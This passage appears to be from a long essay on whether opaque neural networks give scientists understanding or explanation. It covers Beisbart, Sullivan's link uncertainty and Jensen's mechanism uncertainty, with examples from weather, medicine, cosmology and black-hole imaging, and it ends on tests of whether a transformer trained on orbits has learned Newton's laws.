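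Beisbart applies the conditions to what the paper calls the *simple setting*, in which a scientist has trained a network, knows what its inputs and outputs stand for, and runs it to predict that something will happen. The question is whether the scientist then understands why it happens. Preparing the data and training the network take skill but don't require knowledge that would explain the phenomenon. Researchers have trained successful networks even where explanations are scarce, for example to predict patients' future illnesses from their medical records. The analysis leaves aside networks that researchers design around a particular scientific problem or build specially to be explainable.

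### A weather forecast as an argument

Beisbart's main example is a group of networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast global weather. Each network receives four quantities, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, at every point of a grid and at two successive times, along with information about terrain and sunlight. It outputs the same four quantities for the next two times. The researchers used almost no knowledge of meteorology, yet the combined forecasts of 32 such networks came close to those of a leading simulation.

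To find out whether a forecast of this kind explains anything, Beisbart rewrites it as an argument:

1. At the starting time, the temperatures and other quantities have these values.
2. Their later values depend on the starting values in the way given by *f*, the mathematical function that the network computes.
3. So, at the later time, the quantities will have those values.

A simulation has the same first premise and the same kind of conclusion. Its second premise is that air obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, or some approximation to them. These equations apply Newton's law of motion to a small parcel of fluid. In words, for each unit of volume,

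density × acceleration = pressure force + friction + gravity.

This premise meets the requirement for an explanation in more than one way. The equations are laws of nature or follow directly from them. They include the forces that cause air to move. They also unify different phenomena, because engineers use the same equations for water in a pipe and air over a wing.

The network's second premise appears to have none of these features. It is not a recognised law, and it includes no cause or mechanism. Its scope is also narrow, since there is no reason to expect a function fitted to weather records to work for water in a pipe. Every network's output follows from some argument of the form "inputs, function, outputs", but Beisbart considers this similarity too superficial to count as unification.

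The Babylonian eclipse forecast fits the same pattern, with the table of 38 possibilities as its second premise. It explains nothing, even though every step is readable. Users of a simulation, by contrast, know that it contains explanatory laws even if they cannot follow all its steps. So Beisbart does not think the problem is quite opacity in Humphreys's sense, which is ignorance of the steps of a computation. Scientists instead lack a description of the network in terms of the weather.

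Beisbart compares networks and simulations mainly on the first condition, but the comparison extends to the others:

| Condition | Scientist who trained the network | Scientist who built the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Has an explanation | Cannot tell whether *f* involves a law, cause or mechanism | Yes, the equations of motion |
| The explanation is correct | Good forecasts support *f* as a whole, but do not single out an explanation | Yes, approximately |
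| Accepts it | Can accept only that *f* works, or that it contains some explanation | Yes |
| Can reason with it | Can run the network, or learn to guess its outputs | Yes, in outline, but not through the whole calculation |
| Has good reasons | For relying on *f*, but not for a particular explanation | Yes, including evidence from other fluids |

The simulation's advantage on the fourth condition is the ability de Regt describes. A forecaster who sees on a map that the pressure changes steeply over a short distance will expect strong wind there, without needing a computer, because a bigger difference in pressure pushes the air harder.

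Real cases can fall in between. Gentine and colleagues (2018) trained a network to replace the part of a climate simulation that handles convection, the rising of warm air that produces storm clouds. Scientists who use such a hybrid can still explain large-scale winds from its equations. But their explanation of why a storm cloud formed would be missing the convection itself, because the network handles that part.

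### Not knowing whether the explanation is there

Beisbart's central finding is that scientists usually cannot tell whether the network contains an explanation of the storm. By "contain", Beisbart means that someone could properly spell out the second premise as a set of assumptions about the target domain, at least one of which is a law, describes a cause or mechanism, or belongs to a unifying pattern of reasoning. The network might compute how unstable the air is and use the result, or it might rely on thousands of small correlations between places on the grid. People normally describe a network by its neurons and connections, and that description does not settle which it does.

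Even if some neurons track instability, the network must also use it to make the forecast, or instability would play no part in the argument. In one well-known case, researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network, but they had built much of Newton's mechanics into it beforehand. Beisbart sums this up as "explanation in, explanation out".

Another problem is that the network outputs values for every grid point, whereas a thunderstorm is a pattern that could appear in many slightly different sets of values. An argument that derives all the exact values therefore includes much that is irrelevant to why the storm occurred. Beisbart rightly does not base the case on this problem, because a simulation also outputs a list of numbers.

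Most of the other conditions fail because the first does. A scientist cannot accept, justify or draw conclusions from an explanation that nobody has stated. Even if researchers extracted one, it might have so many parameters that no one could reason with it. Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, reports an argument by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that a complex explanation is still an explanation, only harder to understand. If that is right, interpretability researchers could find a network's explanation of a storm and still leave meteorologists without the abilities that Hills lists.

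### Weaker ways in which a network can help

Beisbart softens this conclusion by looking for weaker versions of each condition that a scientist could meet. A scientist can believe that a network contains the correct explanation without knowing what it is, much as one can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the address. This belief may be justified if, for example, scientists know that the network relies on air pressure, which they already take to be a cause of wind, and its forecasts keep coming true. Its success would be surprising if it used that information wrongly. But the network might still contain only a *how-possibly* explanation, an account of what could produce the storm, rather than a *how-actually* explanation of what does produce it.

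If one network predicted correctly across an extremely broad range of cases, it would seem likely to be tracking laws or mechanisms, even if we had no prior knowledge of the causes. Beisbart has no objection in principle to this inference, but rejects it for present-day networks because most of them have a narrow range and may succeed by picking up correlations. This part of the verdict is therefore about current systems and could change.

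Scientists can also meet a weaker form of the condition about reasoning. After many runs, a forecaster may develop a feel for which inputs lead the network to predict a thunderstorm. If the network is accurate, the forecaster can then make sound judgements about real storms. Beisbart counts this as a degree of objectual understanding, like the farmer's, because the judgements do not come from an explanation.

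A forecaster could also change the input, run the network again and read off what would have happened. Beisbart replies that the person and the computer then meet the condition together, whereas the original question was about what people understand on their own. This reply is disputable, because Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat modelling as extended cognition, in which thinking can take place partly in people's tools, and few meteorologists could get far with the Navier–Stokes equations unaided. But allowing the computer's help only lets the person and the network answer what-if questions together. Neither can state an explanation from which the answers follow.

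Comparing several runs of a model can reveal more than a single run. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) discuss a machine learning model, not a neural network, trained on records of the Earth's surface temperature and of the influences that change how much energy enters the atmosphere. They ran it once with the human influence from greenhouse gases and once without. The observed warming appeared only in the run that included the human influence. If the model is accurate, this is evidence that human emissions caused at least part of the warming.

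Beisbart accepts the result but points out that the method assumes the model has the connection right and that the input being changed is not a proxy for something else. A network that received barometer readings would forecast more storms if someone lowered the readings, but tampering with a barometer doesn't cause a storm. To rule out such mistakes, researchers must already know a good deal about the causes. Even then, they learn about one cause but not how it works. In the climate case, physicists knew the mechanism from other sources.

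### Whether the conditions are too strict

Neither Hills nor de Regt lists justification as a requirement for understanding, and Hills explicitly allows that someone can understand why something happened without knowing that the explanation is right. But even without that requirement, the network's user would not understand the phenomenon, because they still have no explanation to accept.

A review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objects that just-so stories can meet the book's criteria for understanding. Someone could, for example, explain storms by a weather god who loses his temper whenever the air is warm, damp and unstable. The story is consistent, fits the observations and is easy to reason with, but the listener has no good reason to believe in the god.

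Another way to relax the conditions is to put less weight on truth. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave, and makes intelligibility rather than truth the crucial condition. A forecaster with a good feel for a network nearly has this ability. But de Regt's criterion still requires an explanation, and successful prediction doesn't guarantee one. When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole with a 10-metre shadow is 10 metres tall. A network could learn to calculate heights from shadows and angles, but the shadow is an effect of the pole's height and so doesn't seem to explain it. De Regt is willing to say that in some contexts it does. Most people would find this harder to accept than the conclusion that the network explains nothing.

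A more radical proposal is that networks offer a new kind of explanation. Writing about computer simulations of societies in 1996, Epstein and Axtell suggested that people might one day take "Can you explain it?" to mean "Can you grow it?" Beisbart answers that explaining a phenomenon is a different achievement from reproducing it, and that the distinction is lost if anything that reproduces a phenomenon counts as an explanation. Fitting a bell curve to people's heights describes how heights are spread out but doesn't explain why people grow as tall as they do. Beisbart's answer seems right. The proposal would also change little in practice, because meteorologists who called the network's output an explanation would still want to know what made the storm form.

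### Running a simulation without understanding it

Someone who runs a simulation may know nothing about its equations. A trainee can run a weather simulation, read that a storm is coming and have no idea why. So if people learn little about a domain from using an opaque AI system, perhaps this shows only that people who know little about their tools learn little from them.

Beisbart replies that the fair comparison is with a person who knows how to build the simulation, since the simple setting assumes a person who knows how to train the network. Building a simulation usually takes knowledge of laws or causes, and training a network doesn't. Even if the simulation's user lacks that knowledge, its programmers had it. This reply successfully defends the contrast between the two methods, but the trainee still understands the storm no better than the network's user does. The trainee's advantage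 is that an explanation exists and somebody can teach it, while the network's user may have nobody to ask.

People who build simulations can also struggle to understand them. Gramelsberger and colleagues describe a "dilemma of growth" in models of the whole Earth system: as the models become more complex, this seems to threaten the understanding that scientists want from them. They cite the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe, who regarded understanding as the central goal of climate modelling and said this meant "getting the essence of the mechanism". So a program with the right laws in it is not enough to understand a particular storm or change in climate, because someone still has to work out which of the many processes mattered.

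Parker's *Simulation and understanding in the study of weather and climate* (2014) describes three ways simulations have advanced understanding: by generating substitute observational data, by testing physical hypotheses and by letting scientists experiment on the models themselves. For instance, a meteorologist can turn off the heat that condensing water releases in a simulation and see whether the storm still grows, but can't do the same in a neural network, because it has no labelled term for that heat.

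### Understanding without explanation

All of this assumes that understanding why something happens requires an explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton disagreed in an essay published in 2009, after his death. He identified understanding with the benefits of a good explanation: knowledge of causes, of what is necessary, of what is possible and of how different phenomena fit together. If people can get these benefits another way, they can understand without an explanation. Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* discusses Lipton's examples, three of which bear on networks.

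In one thought experiment, Galileo asks whether heavier objects fall faster. If they do, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster. It cannot do both, so how fast things fall must not depend on their weight. Lipton held that this argument shows why the result must be so without explaining it, because it only derives a contradiction from the opposite assumption. Khalifa thinks Galileo mainly learned that a rival explanation was wrong. A neural network's weather forecast comes with no such argument, so it neither shows its user why the result must be so nor rules out a rival explanation.

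Lipton's expert machine operator looks more like the forecaster with a feel for the network. A scientist who works with a complicated machine for years may learn what causes its behavior without being able to put this into words. But the operator is learning about the machine itself. A forecaster who adjusts a network's inputs learns what causes the network to output a storm, and this is knowledge about storms only if the same changes would have the same effects in the atmosphere. Lipton's other example of wordless understanding depends on a similar match. A person grasps why planets sometimes seem to move backwards by watching a mechanical model of the solar system, and astronomers know that the model's arms move as the planets do.

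The strongest example in favor of learning from an opaque network is about boxing. Baker, the better boxer, has agreed to lose to Able in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Someone who knows about the deal but not the punch can't correctly explain the result, yet understands something about why Able won, because Able would have won anyway. A forecaster could learn something similar by slightly varying the starting temperatures and humidities and finding that the network predicts a storm every time. If the network is accurate for these altered conditions, the storm did not depend on the details of that morning's weather.

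Khalifa agrees with Lipton that such cases involve real understanding, but argues that some correct explanation would always provide more. Someone who knows about both the deal and the punch understands the result better than someone who knows only about the deal. So if Lipton's argument works, the network's user understands a little of why the phenomenon occurs, whereas under Beisbart's conditions the user doesn't understand why at all. The forecaster could truthfully say that a slightly cooler morning would not have prevented the storm, but could not say what set it off.

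## Whether opacity is the obstacle, or missing evidence about the world

Emily Sullivan thinks people can learn why something happens from a model whose workings they can't see, if they have enough evidence that what the model relies on also operates in the world. On this view, a meteorologist who can't say what set off a storm that a neural network forecast is usually wrong to blame the network for being unreadable. Sullivan's argument begins with a model that doesn't need a computer.

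### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether a city could become racially segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He laid out two types of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. In the version Sullivan describes, a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three match it (37.5%) and moves if only two do (25%). The player repeats this until no coin has to move. The rule allows every coin to be in a local minority, yet the board ends up segregated.

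If the coins stand for households and the empty squares for vacant homes, the board provides a how-possibly explanation by showing that mild preferences could segregate a city, but it does not show that they did. A how-actually explanation of a real city's segregation would need evidence that its residents have such preferences and move because of them. Researchers found some limited evidence of this only in the early 1990s, about twenty years after Schelling published the model. If they had found that all segregation came from institutional racism, the model would not have explained any real city, and studying the coins more closely would not have helped.

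Sullivan then asks how much of a model's workings a person needs to see. A program can calculate the factorial of 4, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, in at least two ways. It can treat the problem as 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on down to 1, and only then do the multiplications. Or it can count upwards and keep a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24. A climate scientist whose model needs a factorial can ignore the difference. Nobody needs to know which programming language a version of Schelling's model uses either, or whether it runs on a computer at all. Sullivan calls such hidden details *implementation black boxes*. They matter only if they would change the result or if someone is asking about the program itself.

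The whole argument goes roughly like this:

1. Schelling's model can explain segregation to people who don't know how a computer carries out its steps.
2. So hidden steps do not by themselves prevent a model from explaining something.
3. What kept Schelling's model from explaining real cities was link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting the model to those cities.
4. A neural network hides more than Schelling's model does, but it does not hide everything.
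5. So for neural networks, too, the main obstacle is link uncertainty.

Sullivan includes the fourth premise because she accepts that people could not use the model to explain anything if they knew only that a mixed board goes in and a segregated one comes out. But the builders of a network know what data they trained it on, how the training works and how well it does on new cases. They can also make *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. A map might show, for example, that a network meant to tell wolves from dogs is relying on snow in the background. Sullivan thinks this rough knowledge is enough to explain things with the network.

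### Three networks with the same opacity

To support the conclusion, Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

The first, by Esteva and colleagues (2017), classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or healthy moles, and its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to its chance of being cancerous, and they use appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy. Link uncertainty is therefore low, and Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors understand why a certain mole needs attention and explain this to patients. It can also find new visual patterns for researchers to investigate. The developers trained it mostly on white skin, so this applies only to part of the population.

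Deep Patient, a network from Mount Sinai in New York, predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested its predictions for 78 conditions on 76,214 of those patients who received new diagnoses in 2014. It improved accuracy by 15% and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of the developers, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

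Medical knowledge guided some of the developers' choices, such as leaving out HIV because it depends so much on behaviour. But nobody knows why many of the patterns in the records go with particular diseases, and some of the patterns may not concern disease at all. The network did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient has had the test doesn't help much in predicting the disease. This suggests that for other diseases the network partly relies on doctors' earlier decisions to order a test. Sullivan concludes that researchers can use Deep Patient to form hypotheses but not yet to explain why anyone becomes ill. Clinical trials and long-term studies could make such explanations possible.

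The link to the world is weakest for a network that Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained to guess sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and poses. These have nothing to do with hormones before birth, and Sullivan cites other research that counts against the theory. So we learn nothing from the network about why people have the orientation they do.

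Sullivan reasons that something other than opacity must account for the difference in understanding between the three cases, since all three are equally opaque. The comparison shows that evidence about the world matters, but not that opacity is harmless. If a gardener gives three plants the same small amount of water but different amounts of light, and the one with the most light grows best, the gardener learns that light matters. All three might still have grown better with more water.

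The three cases also differ in what people want to understand. An irregular edge is a sign of melanoma, not its cause, so the skin network helps explain why a doctor should take a biopsy but would do no better than Deep Patient at explaining why a mole became cancerous. With Deep Patient and the face network, Sullivan asks about causes. If we asked only why a certain patient should have a check-up, Deep Patient might do nearly as well as the skin network.

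Sullivan also considers whether the outside evidence, once it exists, could explain the phenomenon without the model. Schelling's model would still be needed, because surveys of people's preferences would not show how mild preferences add up to a segregated city. It is less clear what Deep Patient would still contribute if clinical trials had established the cause of a disease. Sullivan answers that doctors could use the network, together with the trials, to explain to patients what puts them at risk. Sullivan adds that even if models are only temporary tools, it would not follow that people need to understand how they work internally.

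### Whether people need to know what the network computes

Opaque networks clearly provide some understanding if seeing that records can predict schizophrenia, or getting a promising hypothesis, counts as understanding. Explanatory understanding, as Beisbart defines it, requires more, and there is a good case that ignorance of the network hinders it.

The comparison with factorials is the argument's weak point. A climate scientist can ignore how a program calculates factorials because she knows what a factorial is and could check any answer. Nobody has a comparable definition of what a trained network computes. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits might take black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images of that size, and people have labelled some tens of thousands of them. Beyond those, the user knows only that the network is usually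 right. Schelling's model differs from a network in the same way, since Schelling chose its rule and anyone can reason with it, whereas training produces the network's rule.

The theory of why neural networks work on new cases is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, and the networks learned the wrong labels, which they could do only by memorising them. When trained with the correct labels, the same kinds of network do well on images they have never seen, so they must be doing more than memorising. In 2021 the same researchers wrote that a full mathematical account of this difference was still a challenge. Without one, it is hard to be sure that a successful network relies on anything that will hold in new cases, let alone on what causes the phenomenon.

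Sullivan could reply that a network which relies on snow to recognise wolves has a poor link to wolves, so the problem is still link uncertainty. But the reliance on snow is a fact about the network that somebody has to discover, so the two kinds of ignorance are hard to separate. Sullivan accepts much of this in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a later reply to other critics. Sullivan asks there which aspects of a model people need to know about to establish the link, and agrees that the features a network relies on matter more than the programming language. Sullivan still thinks that people generally know enough about networks already, and that the remaining work is mostly outside checks, such as comparisons with other models.

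The critics in that exchange, the philosophers Elay Shech and Michael Tamir, distinguish details that never matter from details that sometimes do (*Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, 2023). The colour of the ink on a subway map makes no difference to a traveller, but which stations the lines connect does. Shech and Tamir think the two kinds should be kept apart, although they also describe cases in which details of the second kind turn out not to matter either. Sullivan answers that no detail is irrelevant in itself, because relevance depends on what someone is trying to understand. Even the programming language matters to an engineer who wants to know why a system crashes in use. This is true, but a doctor who has decided to study the causes of a disease still doesn't know which of the network's hidden details bear on that question.

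Shech and Tamir also distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty. We may lack evidence that a model's patterns are real, or the model's data may represent something other than what people wanted to study. Sullivan largely accepts the distinction and illustrates the second problem with a network that predicted very accurately which pneumonia patients would die. The network rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those in the hospital's records were low-risk, but only because of the treatment they already received. The pattern was real, but a doctor who used the network to decide who needed treatment would have neglected some of the patients who needed it most.

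More testing on the same hospital's records would not have exposed this mistake, because the patients in the test would have had the same treatment. Someone had to find out that the network treated asthma as a good sign. They could have learned this without studying the network's weights, for instance by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without.

### How a network works and what it has learned

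A distinction drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge fits this case. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, summarise it as two dimensions of opacity, one concerning how a network learns and the other what it learns. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* similarly separates details of the model itself from details of its outcomes.

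Two studies in particle physics show how researchers can investigate what a network has learned without examining how it works. Baldi and colleagues (2014) trained networks to pick out rare, interesting events in simulated particle collisions. Physicists usually calculate informative quantities for such programs in advance, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Without these quantities, simpler learning methods did much worse, but a deep network did almost as well, which suggests that it had learned something equivalent from the basic measurements.

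Chang and colleagues (2018) removed information from the data one quantity at a time. They reweighted the simulated collisions so that every value of the particle's mass was equally common and therefore no longer a clue, then trained the network again. For one hypothetical particle, the network now did no better than chance, so it must have been relying on the mass. For another, it still beat chance until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew out. They learned which quantities the network used without having to interpret its weights.

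Researchers can also learn about a network without learning about its domain. For example, they have measured how much information each layer keeps about its input as training goes on, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the input describes particles or patients.

Sullivan's argument is convincing for the first dimension, because the two factorial programs differ only in how they work, and so do the versions of Schelling's model. It is much less convincing for the second. Evidence about the world can connect a model to a disease only if people have some idea of what in the model they are connecting. If a network relies on a blood marker, for example, doctors need to know which one before they can run a trial on it.

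Finding out what a network has learned may also be harder than these two studies suggest. Both used simulated collisions that physicists understood well enough to know which quantities to test. A network that picked up signs of an unexpected particle might rely on a combination of measurements that physicists have no name for, so they would not know what to remove.

### The missing mechanism

Suppose researchers establish that Deep Patient predicts a certain disease from a blood marker, and that the marker appears before the diagnosis in every hospital they check. The marker might cause the disease, an early stage of the disease might cause the marker, or something else, such as diet, might cause both. All three possibilities can fit the records equally well, but a drug that lowers the marker would prevent the disease only if the marker causes it.

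McCormick (2026) argues in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that machine learning does best on data with very many variables, most of them indirect signs of what matters, and that many incompatible mechanisms would normally produce essentially the same relationships in such data. So neither accurate predictions nor a coherent story about them is enough to show that anyone has found the mechanism.

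Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, uses a similar point against Sullivan. Jensen thinks the usual obstacle to understanding is *mechanism uncertainty*, which means not knowing which causes lie behind the dependencies a network has found. They disagree partly about what sort of model a network is. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats networks as highly idealised toy models, like Schelling's. Jensen rejects the comparison, and there is a good reason to, because Schelling proposed a mechanism without evidence that it operated in any city, whereas Deep Patient's developers had evidence from hundreds of thousands of patients but no mechanism to explain it.

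Jensen proposes that networks are more like *phenomenological models*, which capture regularities in observations without stating the mechanism behind them. A classic example is the formula that Johannes Rydberg published in the late 1880s for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off:

1/λ = R × (1/*m*² − 1/*n*²)

Here λ is the wavelength, R is a constant that Rydberg fitted to measurements, and *m* and *n* are whole numbers, with *n* the larger. For *m* = 2 and *n* = 3, the bracket is 1/4 − 1/9, or about 0.139, and the formula gives a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, which matches hydrogen's red line. Physicists accepted that the formula described hydrogen, but they couldn't explain why it involved whole numbers until 1913, when Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in an atom can have only certain energies.

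Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare networks with phenomenological models. They argue that people build networks mostly without using the theory of the field they are modeling, although some theory still plays a role in a weak sense. A physicist could see from Rydberg's formula that whole numbers mattered, which gave Bohr something definite to explain, but a network's user may not be able to find even a clue like that.

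Jensen also thinks that Sullivan exaggerates how far networks provide how-possibly explanations. Sullivan's main example is that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict many different diseases with one model, but this only teaches us about predictability. Schelling's board shows a way segregation could come about, whereas Deep Patient doesn't show any way someone could develop schizophrenia.

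Sullivan partly answers this in the reply to Shech and Tamir, writing that a network can lead scientists to an explanation without being one itself, by pointing to possible causes that they then test. On this view, finding the mechanism is part of reducing link uncertainty, and the dispute with Jensen is partly about words. Still, Jensen's term describes some cases better. The face network did find a real difference between the photographs of gay and straight people on those websites. Wang and Kosinski's mistake was to attribute it to hormones when grooming and poses could account for much of it, and more evidence that the pattern was real would not have corrected that mistake.

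Some uses of a network don't require a mechanistic explanation. In Ratti's example from cancer genomics, networks classify better as they take in more features, but they also become larger and harder to match with the parts and organisation of a cell. This is a serious problem for a biologist who wants to explain how a tumour grows, but not for one who only needs to classify the tumour.

### A test in astronomy

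Sullivan's three networks deal with medicine and psychology, where causes are only partly understood. Astronomers often use machine learning alongside simulations that contain known physics, so the missing mechanism should be less of a problem for them.

To study how matter came to be spread through the universe, cosmologists simulate very large numbers of particles that attract one another by gravity. In *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*, Meskhidze (2023) writes that observations have become so precise that running all the simulations needed to interpret them is impractical, and cosmologists have turned to machine learning instead. Meskhidze argues that this can still give them understanding because, as Doboszewski and Elder summarise the argument, the simulations already contain the important physics. The comparison with factorials works here because cosmologists know which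 calculation the network replaces and can run the full simulation now and then to check it. But the explanation comes from the simulation, and the network only reduces the computation needed to use it.

A network can also fail to learn the physics in the simulations it is trained on. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes to estimate how much matter a universe contains. Given a single galaxy, a network could get within about 10% of the right figure. But networks trained on IllustrisTNG simulations failed on galaxies from SIMBA simulations, and vice versa. This outside check revealed the problem, as Sullivan would expect, but it didn't show what the networks had relied on, so it was hard to tell whether the fault lay in the networks or in the simulations.

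One possible remedy is to build more physics into the network. Meskhidze (2024) discusses this in *Beyond Classification and Prediction* as a response to worries about opacity. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that an ordinary network does not represent the thing it makes predictions about, but that a network whose layout follows from a theory can.

Black holes are a harder test, because astronomers cannot get near them or experiment on them. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to image two very large black holes, M87\* in another galaxy and Sagittarius A\* at the centre of ours. The telescopes collect only a small part of the information needed for a complete image, so many different images fit the data, and an algorithm has to fill the gaps with assumptions. The collaboration published its first image, of M87\*, in 2019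 from observations made in 2017. This slow processing is one reason astronomers are interested in faster machine-learning methods.

Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust such a method without opening the black box, under certain conditions. Its training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must track the biases their choices introduce. They should first try the method where other methods have already given results. If they use it on something new, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

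A search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images comes close to meeting these conditions. More than 11,000 volunteers looked for asteroid trails in the images, and scientists used the results to train a classifier. It found 2,487 new trails in the full archive, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. The classifier is opaque, but people know what an asteroid trail looks like and can check each one. They learn from it where the asteroids are, which is all they wanted to know.

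To interpret the image of Sagittarius A\*, astronomers simulate hot, magnetised gas falling towards a black hole, using equations that physicists wrote down themselves. They compared these simulations with eleven facts from observation, and none matched all eleven. Six of the more experimental ones seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The astronomers couldn't tell whether the simulations were missing some physics, one of the measurements was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault. Doboszewski and Elder therefore call these simulations opaque, even though they involve no machine learning. Here opacity does limit what people understand about the black hole, because they can't trace a failure back to the assumption that caused it.

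A machine learning method called PRIMO shows how this can affect later work. It is not a neural network, and its algorithm is fairly easy to follow. PRIMO learned a set of basic patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, and it finds the combination of patterns that best fits the telescope's data. For M87\*, this produced an image about twice as sharp as the original, with detail finer than the telescopes can resolve. The extra detail comes from the simulations, which link the fine structure of a ring to its broad shape. This is fairly reassuring for M87\*, because some simulations match the observations of that black hole, and because a version of PRIMO trained on random patterns could also reconstruct images of black holes, though it needed more patterns. For Sagittarius A\*, any errors in the simulations would carry over into PRIMO's images. An astronomer could understand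 every step of the algorithm and still not know whether the gas around that black hole behaves as the simulations assume.

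## Whether accurate prediction shows that a system has found the underlying law

People who cannot read a network often infer from its accuracy that it has captured how its domain works. They reason that it could hardly predict so many cases correctly by luck, so the law must be somewhere in the weights, even if nobody can state it yet. Planetary orbits are a good test of this inference because the law that governs them is now known, and astronomers could predict orbits well for decades before anyone knew it.

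### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He also found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³), or about 11.9 Earth years, and it does. But Kepler's rules don't explain why planets move this way, and they apply only to orbits.

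Isaac Newton explained them with a force that acts between any two bodies:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's second law of motion adds that force equals mass times acceleration. A planet that circles the Sun at distance *r* in time *T* has an acceleration of 4π²*r*/*T*². If the planet's mass is *m* and the Sun's is *M*, then

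*G* × *M* × *m* / *r*² = *m* × 4π²*r* / *T*², so *T*² = (4π² / *GM*) × *r*³

which is Kepler's rule about years. The planet's own mass cancels out, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit. Newton's law also covers tides, falling stones and the small departures from perfect ellipses that planets cause by pulling on one another. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune by working out what was pulling Uranus off its expected path.

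Kepler's accurate rules were a step towards Newton's law, but accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a rule reflects an underlying law. In the 18th century Johann Bode promoted a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, measured in units of the Earth's distance: 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* recounts astronomers' excitement when Uranus was found near a distance the formula predicted. The formula gives 19.6 for Uranus, and the true figure is 19.2. For Neptune, however, it gives 38.8, and the true figure is 30.1. The formula had no known mechanism behind it, and astronomers could not have learned this from its success with Uranus.

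Someone who knows Newton's law of gravitation can predict the rest of a planet's orbit, but they can also answer other questions about the same planets, such as how strong the force on each one is. They use the same law for every solar system. One way to test whether a network has found the law is to check whether it can do these things too.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. They wrote each system as a sequence of positions at regular intervals, for a total of 20 billion coordinates, each rounded to one of 7,000 values. The network learned to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, it scored above 0.9999 on *R*², a measure of fit on which 1 is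 perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays still.

The researchers tested whether the network had also found Newton's mechanics by examining its *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern a learning system tends to settle on when several fit the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, because each number is double the last, or with 14, because the gaps grow by two. Both answers fit, so the choice depends on the person's habits. Similarly, a network that has found Newton's mechanics should make Newtonian guesses when it learns a new task from a few examples.

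A simpler case from the same study shows how the test works. A counter starts on square 1 of a five-square track, and a network trains on long lists of its moves (left, right or stay). The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square 2. The researchers assign each square a 0 or a 1 at random. They then *fine-tune* the network, or train it a little further, on 100 lists, each labelled with the 0 or 1 of the square where it ends, and have it label new lists. If the network keeps track of the counter's square, it will give the same label to any two lists that end in the same place, and often different labels to lists that end in different places. The researchers repeat this with 100 random labellings and score both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

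The transformer always predicted a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. After training on 20 million games, a transformer predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time, but it was no better than an untrained network at treating identical boards alike. It tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, and its training had only required it to distinguish boards whose next moves differed. The training had still taught it a lot about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to say which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained network. So this test can miss knowledge that a network has but doesn't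 use when it has few examples to learn from.

For the solar systems, Vafa and colleagues replaced the square with the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next under Newton's laws. The network did poorly, often making similar guesses for systems in very different states and different guesses for systems in nearly the same state.

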